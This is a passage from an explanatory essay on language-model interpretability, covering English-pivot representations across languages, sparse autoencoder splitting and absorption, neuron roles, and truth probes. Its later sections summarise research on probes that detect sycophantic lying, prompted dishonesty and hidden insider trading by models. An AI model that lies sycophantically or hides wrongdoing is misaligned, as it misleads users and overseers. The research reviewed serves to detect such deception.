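- **Arithmetic.** Llama's vectors for "5+3" and "five plus three" were similar, and those for "5+3" and "two plus six" were more similar than those for sums with different values.
- **Code.** After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured the English word "and" over the token that actually came next. Before an argument of a function, they favoured the argument's name, such as "end", over the value in the program.
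- **Images.** In two models that take both pictures and text, photographs were closer to their own captions than to other captions.
- **Sound.** An audio model's vectors for ten-second clips were closest to matching labels such as "duck quacking".

The bias towards English words is weaker for numbers and images than for Chinese text. When Llama 3 predicted a number, the English word and the numeral were about equally probable until around layer 25, after which the numeral was more probable. When one of the image models was given a plain coloured square, the nearest token in its best layers was the right colour word only a little over 20% of the time. That is far above chance in a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, but too low to conclude that the model turns pictures into English.

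All of this is correlational, so Wu and colleagues also intervened on the middle layers using English words:

| Input | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | Add the difference between "Good" and "Bad", or the reverse | Shifted the sentiment about as well as words from the text's own language |
| "4=1+" | Shift the vector from "three" towards "two" | Up to over 90% of sums came out in the form "4=1+2+1" |
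| Python's `range(end)` | Add "start" and subtract "end" | Up to 67% changed to the form `range(0, end)` |
| Image with two colours | Replace one colour with the word for a third | Over 80% of answers named the new colour and the untouched one, at the best layer |
| Animal sound | Shift from the animal's name towards another animal's | Changed the probability that the model called it a mammal |

The arithmetic result is the most impressive, because the model didn't repeat only the word it was given but wrote "2" and then added "+1", which made the sum correct. The colour experiment covered only 48 cases, and the percentages come from the intervention strengths or layers that worked best. The interventions show that later layers can use English word vectors in place of a picture or a sound, but not that the model produces such vectors without intervention.

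### How much depends on the training text

If the pivot comes from the training text, a more balanced mix of languages should weaken it. The main test case is BLOOM, whose training text is only 31.3% English. Wu and colleagues found no clear dominant language in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning, but its vectors for translations were still similar. A model can therefore share representations between languages without a pivot, so evidence of sharing isn't by itself evidence for the dominant-language view.

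Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, studied a smaller version of BLOOM as it answered factual questions in Chinese. Its middle-to-upper layers showed a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages, whereas those of Llama 2 showed mostly English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) similarly reports that a version of Llama with extra training on Japanese had Japanese words in its middle layers when it processed Japanese. A model trained on both English and Japanese from the start showed almost no English in those layers on tasks entirely in Japanese.

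Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, measured the effect in free writing. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens before the model produced the word itself. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, the least multilingual of the four, and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual. The training mix can't fully explain the difference, though, because Mixtral went through English more than Llama 3.1 did even in French and German, which both models had learned well.

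All the models often selected nouns and verbs in English first, but Llama and Aya rarely did this for prepositions and articles. In a French sentence about a boat on a lake, for example, Llama first selected "water", "lake" and "sun" in English, but it did not first select English equivalents for "du" or "le". This fits the use of English as a pivot for concepts better than word-by-word translation.

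### Thinking in English, or only readable in English?

Much of this evidence comes from the logit lens, which can show a concept only as a word in some language. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that an audio model's middle layers showed the word for "music" in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once, when both the music clip and the prompt were in English. The Chinese word ranked first on 30% of music clips but only 6% of other clips, so it didn't appear merely because it is a common token. The simplest interpretation is that the model has one concept that lies near all five words. If the English word is usually the nearest, that shows where the concept lies, but it doesn't show that the model has translated anything.

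Steering experiments provide evidence that doesn't depend on reading tokens. Schut and colleagues used steering vectors to try to make models write about a topic, such as animals, in a given language. Vectors from English sentences worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language. They argue that the source language should make no difference in a neutral space, and conclude that the models make their main decisions in a space close to English.

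I don't think this settles whether the shared space is built on the dominant language. A model trained mostly on English probably also represents the meaning of English sentences more accurately, so an English steering vector may be a less noisy estimate of a language-neutral concept. Dumas and colleagues found that averaging a concept vector over languages improves it, which shows that the vectors from single languages contain errors. English also had no clear advantage in Wu and colleagues' sentiment experiment.

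Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching to distinguish the two possibilities. They took passages that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. Then they copied the vector at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied the vector from a good run on a different passage. If both copies have the same effect, the vector has no information specific to the passage.

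In Gemma 3 4B, copying the vector at layers 15 and 16 made the model write English, and a vector from the wrong passage worked just as well. Only at layer 17 did the right passage begin to matter. In a reading test with four options per question, a vector from the same question in another language raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. A vector from a different question left it near chance. Switching the output to a language other than English mostly required a later layer and often failed. All three models showed the same order:

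| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content | Other output language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Copying the English signal in the middle layers changes what the model writes, so the signal is not just an artifact of the logit lens. But it was the same whatever the passage said. It works like a setting for the output language and contains no English version of the text. Calling it a "default" may be too strong, since the good runs in these experiments included an explicit request for English.

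Overall, the evidence supports the claims that concepts in these models lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, and that the models tend towards English output until later layers correct it. It doesn't support the popular idea that a model translates a question into English, works out the answer there, and translates it back.

### Facts that a model knows in only one language

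Models often fail to recall in one language a fact they know in another, which suggests that their middle layers are not fully shared. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) found such failures in a test of 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 12 languages. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the right answer in all 12 for only 5.3% of the facts, and OLMo 2 7B, which is more English-centred, for 1.7%. These are small models, and larger ones are more consistent.

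A model may reach the right answer in the shared space but fail to express it in the language of the question. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers favoured "Ottawa", but it answered with the Chinese for "Toronto". *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) estimated that in 21.7% of Llama 3.2 3B's wrong answers, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers but did not carry through to the output. The model could often translate the same words when asked to, so Lu and colleagues added a vector that makes its activations more like those during translation. This raised the share of correct final answers from 40% to 68% among cases where the correct English answer had appeared in the middle layers.

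In the other 78.3% of errors, the correct English answer never appeared. Some of these errors may involve facts that the model hasn't learned in any language, but others seem to occur when the model maps the question into the shared space. For example, it may not connect the Japanese name for France with what it has learned about France. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models and 17 languages. If a model couldn't translate either the subject or the answer of a fact between two languages, it gave the right answer in both languages less than 10% of the time.

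Adding the English name in brackets after the original one, with the rest of the question unchanged, raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 13B from 43% to 56% and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 71% to 76%. The larger gain for OLMo 2 13B makes sense, because it is the more English-centred model. But being able to translate the names is not enough, since Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one of the two in nearly every case and still got only 64% of the facts right in both languages.

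None of these studies can show whether a correct answer in, say, Persian comes from English text or from Persian text that contains the same fact. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They trained a small English model further on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence that mentioned the subjects of 500 test facts. Any knowledge of those facts in Persian then had to come mainly from English.

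The model trained on Persian text without the tested facts had to pick the right answer from five similar options. Of the facts it got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 59.7% for a model trained on the full Persian text. The original English model, which had seen no Persian, scored 27.5%, so the real transfer was small. Deleting a similar amount of unrelated text did not lower the score, so the missing facts caused the drop.

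Transfer also depended on how often a subject appeared in English. For globally known subjects the figure was 41.5%, but for subjects from the Persian-speaking world it was 25.0%, no better than for the model without any Persian. The typical Persian subject appeared 284 times in the English text, and the typical global one about 196,000 times. The model has only 572 million parameters, and Persian shares no script with English, so transfer may be better with other models or languages. Still, the result shows that a model relying on English can transfer little knowledge of subjects that English text rarely mentions.

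A model's answers can differ between languages even when it has not failed to retrieve a fact. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four recent models questions that can have several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two passports. The answers shifted with the language of the question, more for occupations than for capitals. Asking Gemma 3 12B in English to answer from the perspective of, say, a German moved its answers towards those it gives in German, so those answers were also available to it in English.

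### Words without an exact translation

Unlike "Ottawa", "consent" doesn't have an exact equivalent in every language. The German Civil Code, for instance, distinguishes *Einwilligung*, given before an act, from *Genehmigung*, given afterwards. English speakers might use "consent" for both. If a model actually translated the two words into English before processing them, it would lose the difference.

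A pivot made of concepts can preserve a distinction that the English word "consent" doesn't make, such as the one in German law between *Einwilligung* (consent given beforehand) and *Genehmigung* (consent given afterwards). Suppose a space has two dimensions, one for consent and one for timing, with "consent" at (1, 0), *Einwilligung* at (0.8, 0.6) and *Genehmigung* at (0.8, −0.6). Each German word has a cosine of 0.8 with "consent", but only 0.28 with the other. The logit lens might show "consent" for both, although the model keeps them well apart. Finding an English word in the middle layers therefore doesn't show that the model has adopted the English concept. We'd have to check whether the second dimension exists and whether later layers use it.

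A second language can also influence how a model represents English concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models that differed mainly in whether they learned only English or English plus one of eight other languages. After aligning the models on 3,000 common English words, they compared where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as where "wedding dress" falls between red and white. The bilingual models differed from the English-only models more than the English-only models differed from each other, and the differences were largest in the middle layers. So even the English concepts in a multilingual model may be partly a blend of languages. However, these models were trained on only about 50 million tokens of each language, and the effect may be different in large models.

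*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two commercial models gave dissimilar answers to over 55% of matched English and Swahili prompts about social concepts. Such differences don't reveal much about how the models represent these concepts, because the models may have separate concepts for the two languages or one concept that they express differently.

The risk of losing a distinction is greater when a model reasons in written English. A vector close to "consent" can still encode whether approval came before or after the act, but the written word "consent" doesn't. Unless the model goes back to the German text, it may treat approval given after a medical procedure as if the patient had agreed beforehand. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes AI agents that translate tasks into English and plan in English. They complied less than 1% of the time when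 told to reason in the language of the task. However, the agents that relied most on translation became less consistent between languages when that step was removed. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English, but it also found translation errors that reasoning in the original language would probably have avoided.

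## The view that concepts are split into many narrow features

On the fragmentation view, a model has separate representations for signed hospital forms, sexual consent and website terms, and "consent" is only the label that people put on the collection. Both previous views instead assume that the model has one concept of consent, which is either neutral between languages or close to English.

The main argument for this view is that larger SAEs keep producing narrower latents. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a small SAE and three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Likewise, a larger SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Researchers call the replacement of one latent by several narrower ones feature splitting. If splitting continues however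 large the SAE gets, it is hard to justify calling any one broad latent the model's concept.

### Splitting in the first-letter task

To study splitting, researchers need a concept with a known right answer for every input. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They ran the model's activations at that word through existing SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For comparison, they trained a linear probe to recognise each letter and tested it on words held out from training.

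In one SAE, "starts with L" was split between two latents, one active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that begin with a capital "L". To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier on the single most useful latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the right words and raises few false alarms. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. The second latent clearly raised F1 for "L", but extra latents made little difference for "N".

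Splits were more common in sparser SAEs, which have fewer latents active per token. This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, because both latents are easy to recognise and together they recover the general concept.

### Absorption

Another SAE had a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most S words but not on "short", where a latent for "short" was active instead. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the narrow latent replaces the general one on words that the general one would otherwise cover.

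They confirmed this by ablation, switching off a latent and measuring how much the model's preference for the right letter fell. For the word "short", switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active. It therefore added roughly as much "starts with S" to the activation as the main latent normally would. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

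The training objective explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as $u$ and the rest of the meaning of "short" as $v$, two perpendicular vectors of length 1. Its activation for "short" is then $u + v$. An SAE with one latent for $u$ and one for $v$ rebuilds this exactly and pays a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. An SAE with a latent along $u + v$ also rebuilds it exactly, using that latent alone, and pays only

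$$\lambda\,\|u + v\| = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

The second solution always has a lower loss, but it requires the "starts with S" latent to stay off for "short". Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in a simulation with four made-up features and four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed solution when one feature occurred only together with another.

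To estimate how common absorption is in real models, they looked for words on which none of a letter's latents was active although the probe still recognised the letter. They then ablated the latents that were active. If one had a much larger effect than any other, and its direction had some overlap with the probe's, they counted an absorption:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words whose letter the probe recognises}}$$

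The absorption rate rose with both the width and the sparsity of the SAE. A wider dictionary has more room for latents that respond to single words, and each of these can absorb a more general feature. Every SAE tested showed absorption, including some for Qwen and Llama models. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure misses cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. The measure also stops working after layer 17, by which point attention has moved the information about the letter to another position.

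A latent for consent could likewise be inactive on surgical consent forms because a latent for those forms has absorbed it. Someone who looked only at the active latents would conclude that the model treats surgical consent as a separate concept. In the first-letter task, the equivalent conclusion would be wrong, because the model has a single concept of "starts with S" even though the dictionary splits it across several latents. The probe correctly classifies S words that it was not trained on, and the part of the "short" latent that the model uses lies along the probe's direction.

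### Swapping latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether a large enough SAE could give the definitive list of a model's features, as researchers once hoped. Such a list would be complete, with no features missing, and atomic, with no feature that breaks down further. The main experiments used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

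To test completeness, the researchers moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the latent in the smaller SAE with the most similar direction.
2. If the cosine between the two was below 0.7, they classed the larger SAE's latent as novel and added it to the smaller SAE.
3. If the cosine was higher, adding the latent would have represented the same information twice. They therefore removed the matching latents from the smaller SAE and put the larger SAE's versions in their place.

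The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel ones, meaning latents without a close match in the SAE with 768. One of them was for the phrase "make sure". Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE improved its reconstruction on average, so it had been missing information. The researchers found novel latents at every step up to a dictionary of 12,288 latents, and concluded that the smaller SAEs are incomplete.

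Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, so they looked more like combinations than splits. The sparsity penalty favours such combinations, like the hospital permission latent in the earlier example. A large dictionary might therefore have nine latents, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes, although six latents for the individual colours and shapes would carry the same information.

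To find out whether real latents are combinations of this kind, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions of a large SAE instead of on activations from text. It learned 2,304 meta-latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary small SAEs. The researchers therefore concluded that the latents of large SAEs are often not atomic.

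This weakens the argument from splitting, because narrow latents may consist largely of general parts. A latent for surgical consent might be little more than "consent" plus "surgery". But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so each narrow latent may also contain something specific to it. The researchers also studied only two small models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

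### Different dictionaries for the same model

The features an SAE finds also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They saw the same problem in several layers of three models. The SAEs described earlier, which use ReLU and a penalty on activity, were more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a list of the features the model truly uses.

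If one dictionary training run gives two latents for consent and another gives five, neither number is a property of the model. This instability is still compatible with fragmentation, because a model with far more narrow features than the dictionary has room for could also yield a different selection in each run.

### Words with several senses

A good SAE dictionary should separate the different meanings of a word. Minegishi and colleagues found that SAEs for GPT-2 small became better at this from about layer 6 of 12. The most active latent for "space" promoted words such as "flight" and "gravity" in a sentence about astronauts, but "Layout" and "occupied" when the word referred to the space between someone's teeth. Larger dictionaries did better, but the gains levelled off at about 64 times as many latents as the model has dimensions.

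A good dictionary must also give the same top latent for two uses of one sense. One whose latents were active at random would fail this test, even though it would almost never give the same top latent for two different senses. In the layer where Minegishi and colleagues compared parts of the model, SAEs trained on the output of the attention heads separated different senses best but were worse at identifying when the sense was the same.

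Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that shared spelling distorts many measurements of superposition. If a neuron responds to both kinds of "bank", researchers may conclude that the model has packed two unrelated concepts into it, when the neuron may only be detecting the word. To separate the effects of spelling and meaning, Ait Hou and Hwa measured how similar the neurons' activations were in four kinds of sentence pair, which these examples illustrate:

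| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | A: "bank" for money, twice | B: "bank" for money and "bank" of a river |
| **Different words** | C: "car" and "automobile" | D: "bank" and "violin" |

They then compared the two mixed cases:

$$R = \frac{B - C}{A - D}$$

A positive *R* means that sharing a word makes the activations more similar than sharing a meaning does. *R* was positive in all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning, which gives an *R* of 0.45. If the effects of word and meaning are additive, the word's share of the total is $(1 + R)/2$, or about 72%.

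In GPT-2, *R* fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones. *R* was between 0.71 and 0.88 in the vectors that the models assign to tokens before any processing. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do not just inherit the effect from these vectors, but judging by these values, much of it seems to start there and fade as the layers use the context.

SAEs can split a concept whose meaning stays the same, as with capital and lowercase "L", yet fail to separate different senses of a word. In GPT-2, 18–32% of the latents active on ambiguous words, depending on the layer, responded similarly to both senses, and a dictionary four times as large gave almost the same result.

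One of their examples is less convincing. A latent responded similarly to both senses of 232 different words, and they describe it as detecting word form. But it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can hardly be detecting the form of any particular word.

A test of whether medical and political "consent" share neurons should include sentences that express consent without the word, such as "she agreed to it", to rule out an effect of spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa deliberately chose word senses with little in common, so the medical and political senses of "consent" probably share more meaning than the senses in their examples.

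### Does the splitting come from the model or the SAE?

SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations while keeping feature activity low, not to find the most general concepts. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues theoretically that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", which are sets of concepts where one includes the others. If so, SAEs should split any concept that has common subtypes, even when the model represents the general concept. *C²R* (2026) proposes an additional training term that reduces both splitting and absorption. This term changes the SAE and not the model, so any splitting it removes must have come from the SAE.

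SAEs can also make the opposite mistake and merge separate features into one latent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an SAE cannot reliably separate two features by reconstruction alone if they always occur together. For example, if consent and a signature always appeared together in the SAE's training text, one latent could cover both even if the model represented them separately.

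We cannot tell from good reconstruction which kind of error has occurred. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), notes that an SAE can score well on the usual tests while splitting one of the model's features into several latents. It also cites a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests.

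*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that SAEs and other methods can give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. A simple control would be to train the same kind of SAE on a model with random weights. If this SAE's latents split in the same way, the splitting is weak evidence about what the trained model has learned.

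A more direct test would be whether a general direction carries over to new cases. Researchers could train a probe on some kinds of consent and test it on another kind. If the model has only narrow representations, the probe should do little better than chance on the new kind, as long as shared words don't help it. If the probe works, researchers would still have to remove its direction and check whether the model's behaviour changes on the new kind. Results for "starts with S" were good on both tests.

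If a probe for a concept failed outside the setting it was trained in, that would be much better evidence of fragmentation than a dictionary that splits the concept into several latents. There are some signs of this in truth probes that work in only one subject area. Separate latents for pictures and text are weaker evidence, for the same reasons as other split latents.

### Neurons with one main job

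Neurons are part of the model itself, so if they are narrow, an SAE did not cause it. Cammarata trained versions of the image-recognition model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. One neuron covered many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while separate neurons responded to specific kinds in the larger ones.

This is stronger evidence for fragmentation than any result from SAEs. It also fits Riemenschneider and Frank's explanation that languages share representations because capacity is limited, which would make sharing less necessary in larger models. But InceptionV1 was trained to sort photographs into categories that include types of car, so its training directly rewarded distinguishing between those types. The larger versions may also have a general direction for cars, spread over several neurons.

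In recent work on language models, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave more detailed evidence from a larger Qwen model. Most of its neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles, and describe a Colorado neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

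Not everyone agrees that this makes models easy to understand. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

Even if the claims are right, they don't show that each concept has one neuron. Fifty neurons could each represent a different kind of consent. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that the many neurons behind one fact generally represent concepts related to it.

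Larger models also use more neurons per token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest, although the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These figures don't show how many neurons serve any one concept, but they are large enough that a concept could be spread across many neurons.

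Narrow neurons could still produce a common representation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Each neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Suppose three neurons respond to medical, sexual and political consent, and add the vectors

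$$w_i = 0.6\,c + 0.8\,d_i, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3$$

where *c* is a direction for consent in general, the $d_i$ are specific to each kind, and all four are perpendicular and of length 1. The cosine between any two of the neurons' vectors is only 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees, so they would look like three fairly different concepts. But each neuron adds the same amount along *c*, and a later layer that reads that direction would respond equally to all three kinds of consent.

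## The view that general and specific representations coexist

The three consent neurons fit the view that a model has both general and specific directions for the same concept. A small calculation shows how such a model can look unified to one researcher and fragmented to another.

### One geometry, two readings

Let the vector for a concept in context *i* be

$$v_i = c + o_i$$

The core $c$ has length 3 and is the same in every context. The offset $o_i$ has length 4 and belongs to that context alone. All the offsets are perpendicular to the core and to each other, so each $v_i$ has length 5. These are the proportions of the three consent neurons, so the cosine between any two contexts is the same as before:

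$$\frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_j\|} = \frac{9}{25} = 0.36$$

Two correct measurements of these vectors can lead to different conclusions. Researchers who compare the vectors with each other may conclude that the model has several loosely related concepts, while those who measure how far each vector extends along $c$ get 3 every time and may conclude that it has one.

Averaging brings out the core. The average of *n* contexts contains all of $c$, while the offsets partly cancel and shrink to a combined length of $4/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine between the average and the core is therefore

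$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{9 + 16/n}}$$

The value rises from 0.6 for one context to about 0.83 for four and 0.95 for sixteen. Dumas and colleagues relied on the same effect when they averaged a concept's representations over five languages.

But an average can work as a detector even if there is no core. With the core, the average of four contexts has a dot product of 13 with each of the four and 9 with a fifth context left out of the average. Without the core, the dot product is still 4 with each of the four, but 0 with the fifth. A probe trained on several contexts at once can therefore succeed in all of them by adding up unrelated directions. Telling the two cases apart requires testing the probe on a context left out of its training.

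### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Researchers disagree about whether language models have one representation of truth or several. Some trained a probe on true and false statements about one subject and found that it also worked on other subjects. Others found that probes failed on new subjects, and argued that models encode several distinct notions of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that both groups are right, because a model has truth directions at every level of generality.

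They tested this on five types of truth:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" |
| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information" (correct verdict: not wrong) |

The first four types have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false. A language model wrote the statements and made the false ones in different ways, for example by replacing Paris with Berlin instead of just adding "not". The ethical examples are 4,000 short descriptions of actions, selected from an existing dataset.

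Two further datasets concern lying. For sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then repeated the questions, adding an invented biography of an expert who favoured a particular option. They counted a case as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the expert's. They paired each lie with a case that used the same biography and question, but in which the expert favoured the model's original answer. For the "expectation-inverted" dataset, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then goes against the user's request, so they counted true statements as lies.

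The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B, with linear probes on layer 33. Ying and colleagues scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random honest example above a random dishonest one. Chance is 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe gets the order backwards.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. The probes for the five truth types also worked well on each other's data. For instance, the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. But these five probes scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. This below-chance score is expected, because false statements count as honest in the expectation-inverted data.

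Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that training on a single domain fails to find it.

This conclusion is well supported for the five truth types, since unrelated directions could not produce a transfer score of 0.99. The support is weaker for sycophantic lying, because a joint probe could succeed by adding a sycophancy direction to a separate truth direction. A stronger test would be to train a probe on every other dataset and test it on sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

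Part of the gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods seems to come from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the four non-ethical truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar change, though only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation). Training can therefore change how general a direction is, and developers may separate two cases of a concept without intending to.

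### Why nearly perpendicular probes can still agree

Many pairs of truth probes that transferred well had an ordinary cosine close to zero. Ying and colleagues explain this with a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

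where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data, a table of how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Directions along which the data hardly vary get little weight.

Two probes in two dimensions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.98. The probes differ only in the second dimension, where the activations vary little, so they give nearly the same scores on these activations.

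Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, but the variation in these datasets was concentrated in fewer than 100 of them. The Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores across pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

The formula makes this result less surprising. The Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data and the other's scores correlate closely with its scores, the second probe must also do well. The measure still corrects a mistake in several earlier studies, which treated near-zero ordinary cosines as evidence of separate truth directions. It also doesn't change when the activations are rescaled, so it avoids the problem with coordinates that Yao and colleagues described, at least for comparing two probes.

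### Removing directions to find the others

A good general probe could hide specific directions, and a good specific probe could contain part of a general one. To separate them, Ying and colleagues used a method they call Stratified INLP. INLP, or iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe $w$ and then removes its direction from every activation:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

It then trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. The stratified version does this first with a probe for all domains, then with probes for groups of domains, and finally with a separate probe for each domain. In the core-and-offset example, removing $c$ leaves only the perpendicular offsets, so a probe trained on one context would fail in every other.

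The results followed this pattern. The first general direction correctly classified between 85% of examples (for logical statements) and 100% (for a test about hiding insider trading). With the general directions removed, most of the remaining directions performed well in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere.

A second method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), removes everything a linear probe could use to detect a property while changing the activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues erased one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. The probes for the other domains still worked on their own domains, but each now transferred to some domains and failed on others. Several domains must therefore share directions that the rest lack.

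To estimate the extent of this partial sharing, they fitted a simple model in which every possible group of domains can have its own shared subspace. The best fit gave the most capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains, such as one for ethical, definitional and logical truth. The exact split depends on the assumption that a probe's performance is a sum of contributions from these subspaces. Still, the formula with one core and one offset per context looks too simple to describe representations of truth, because it lacks terms for parts that only some contexts share.

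### A general direction that didn't help

All of this shows what a probe can read, not what the model uses. For a causal test, Ying and colleagues turned to the smaller Llama-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\text{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

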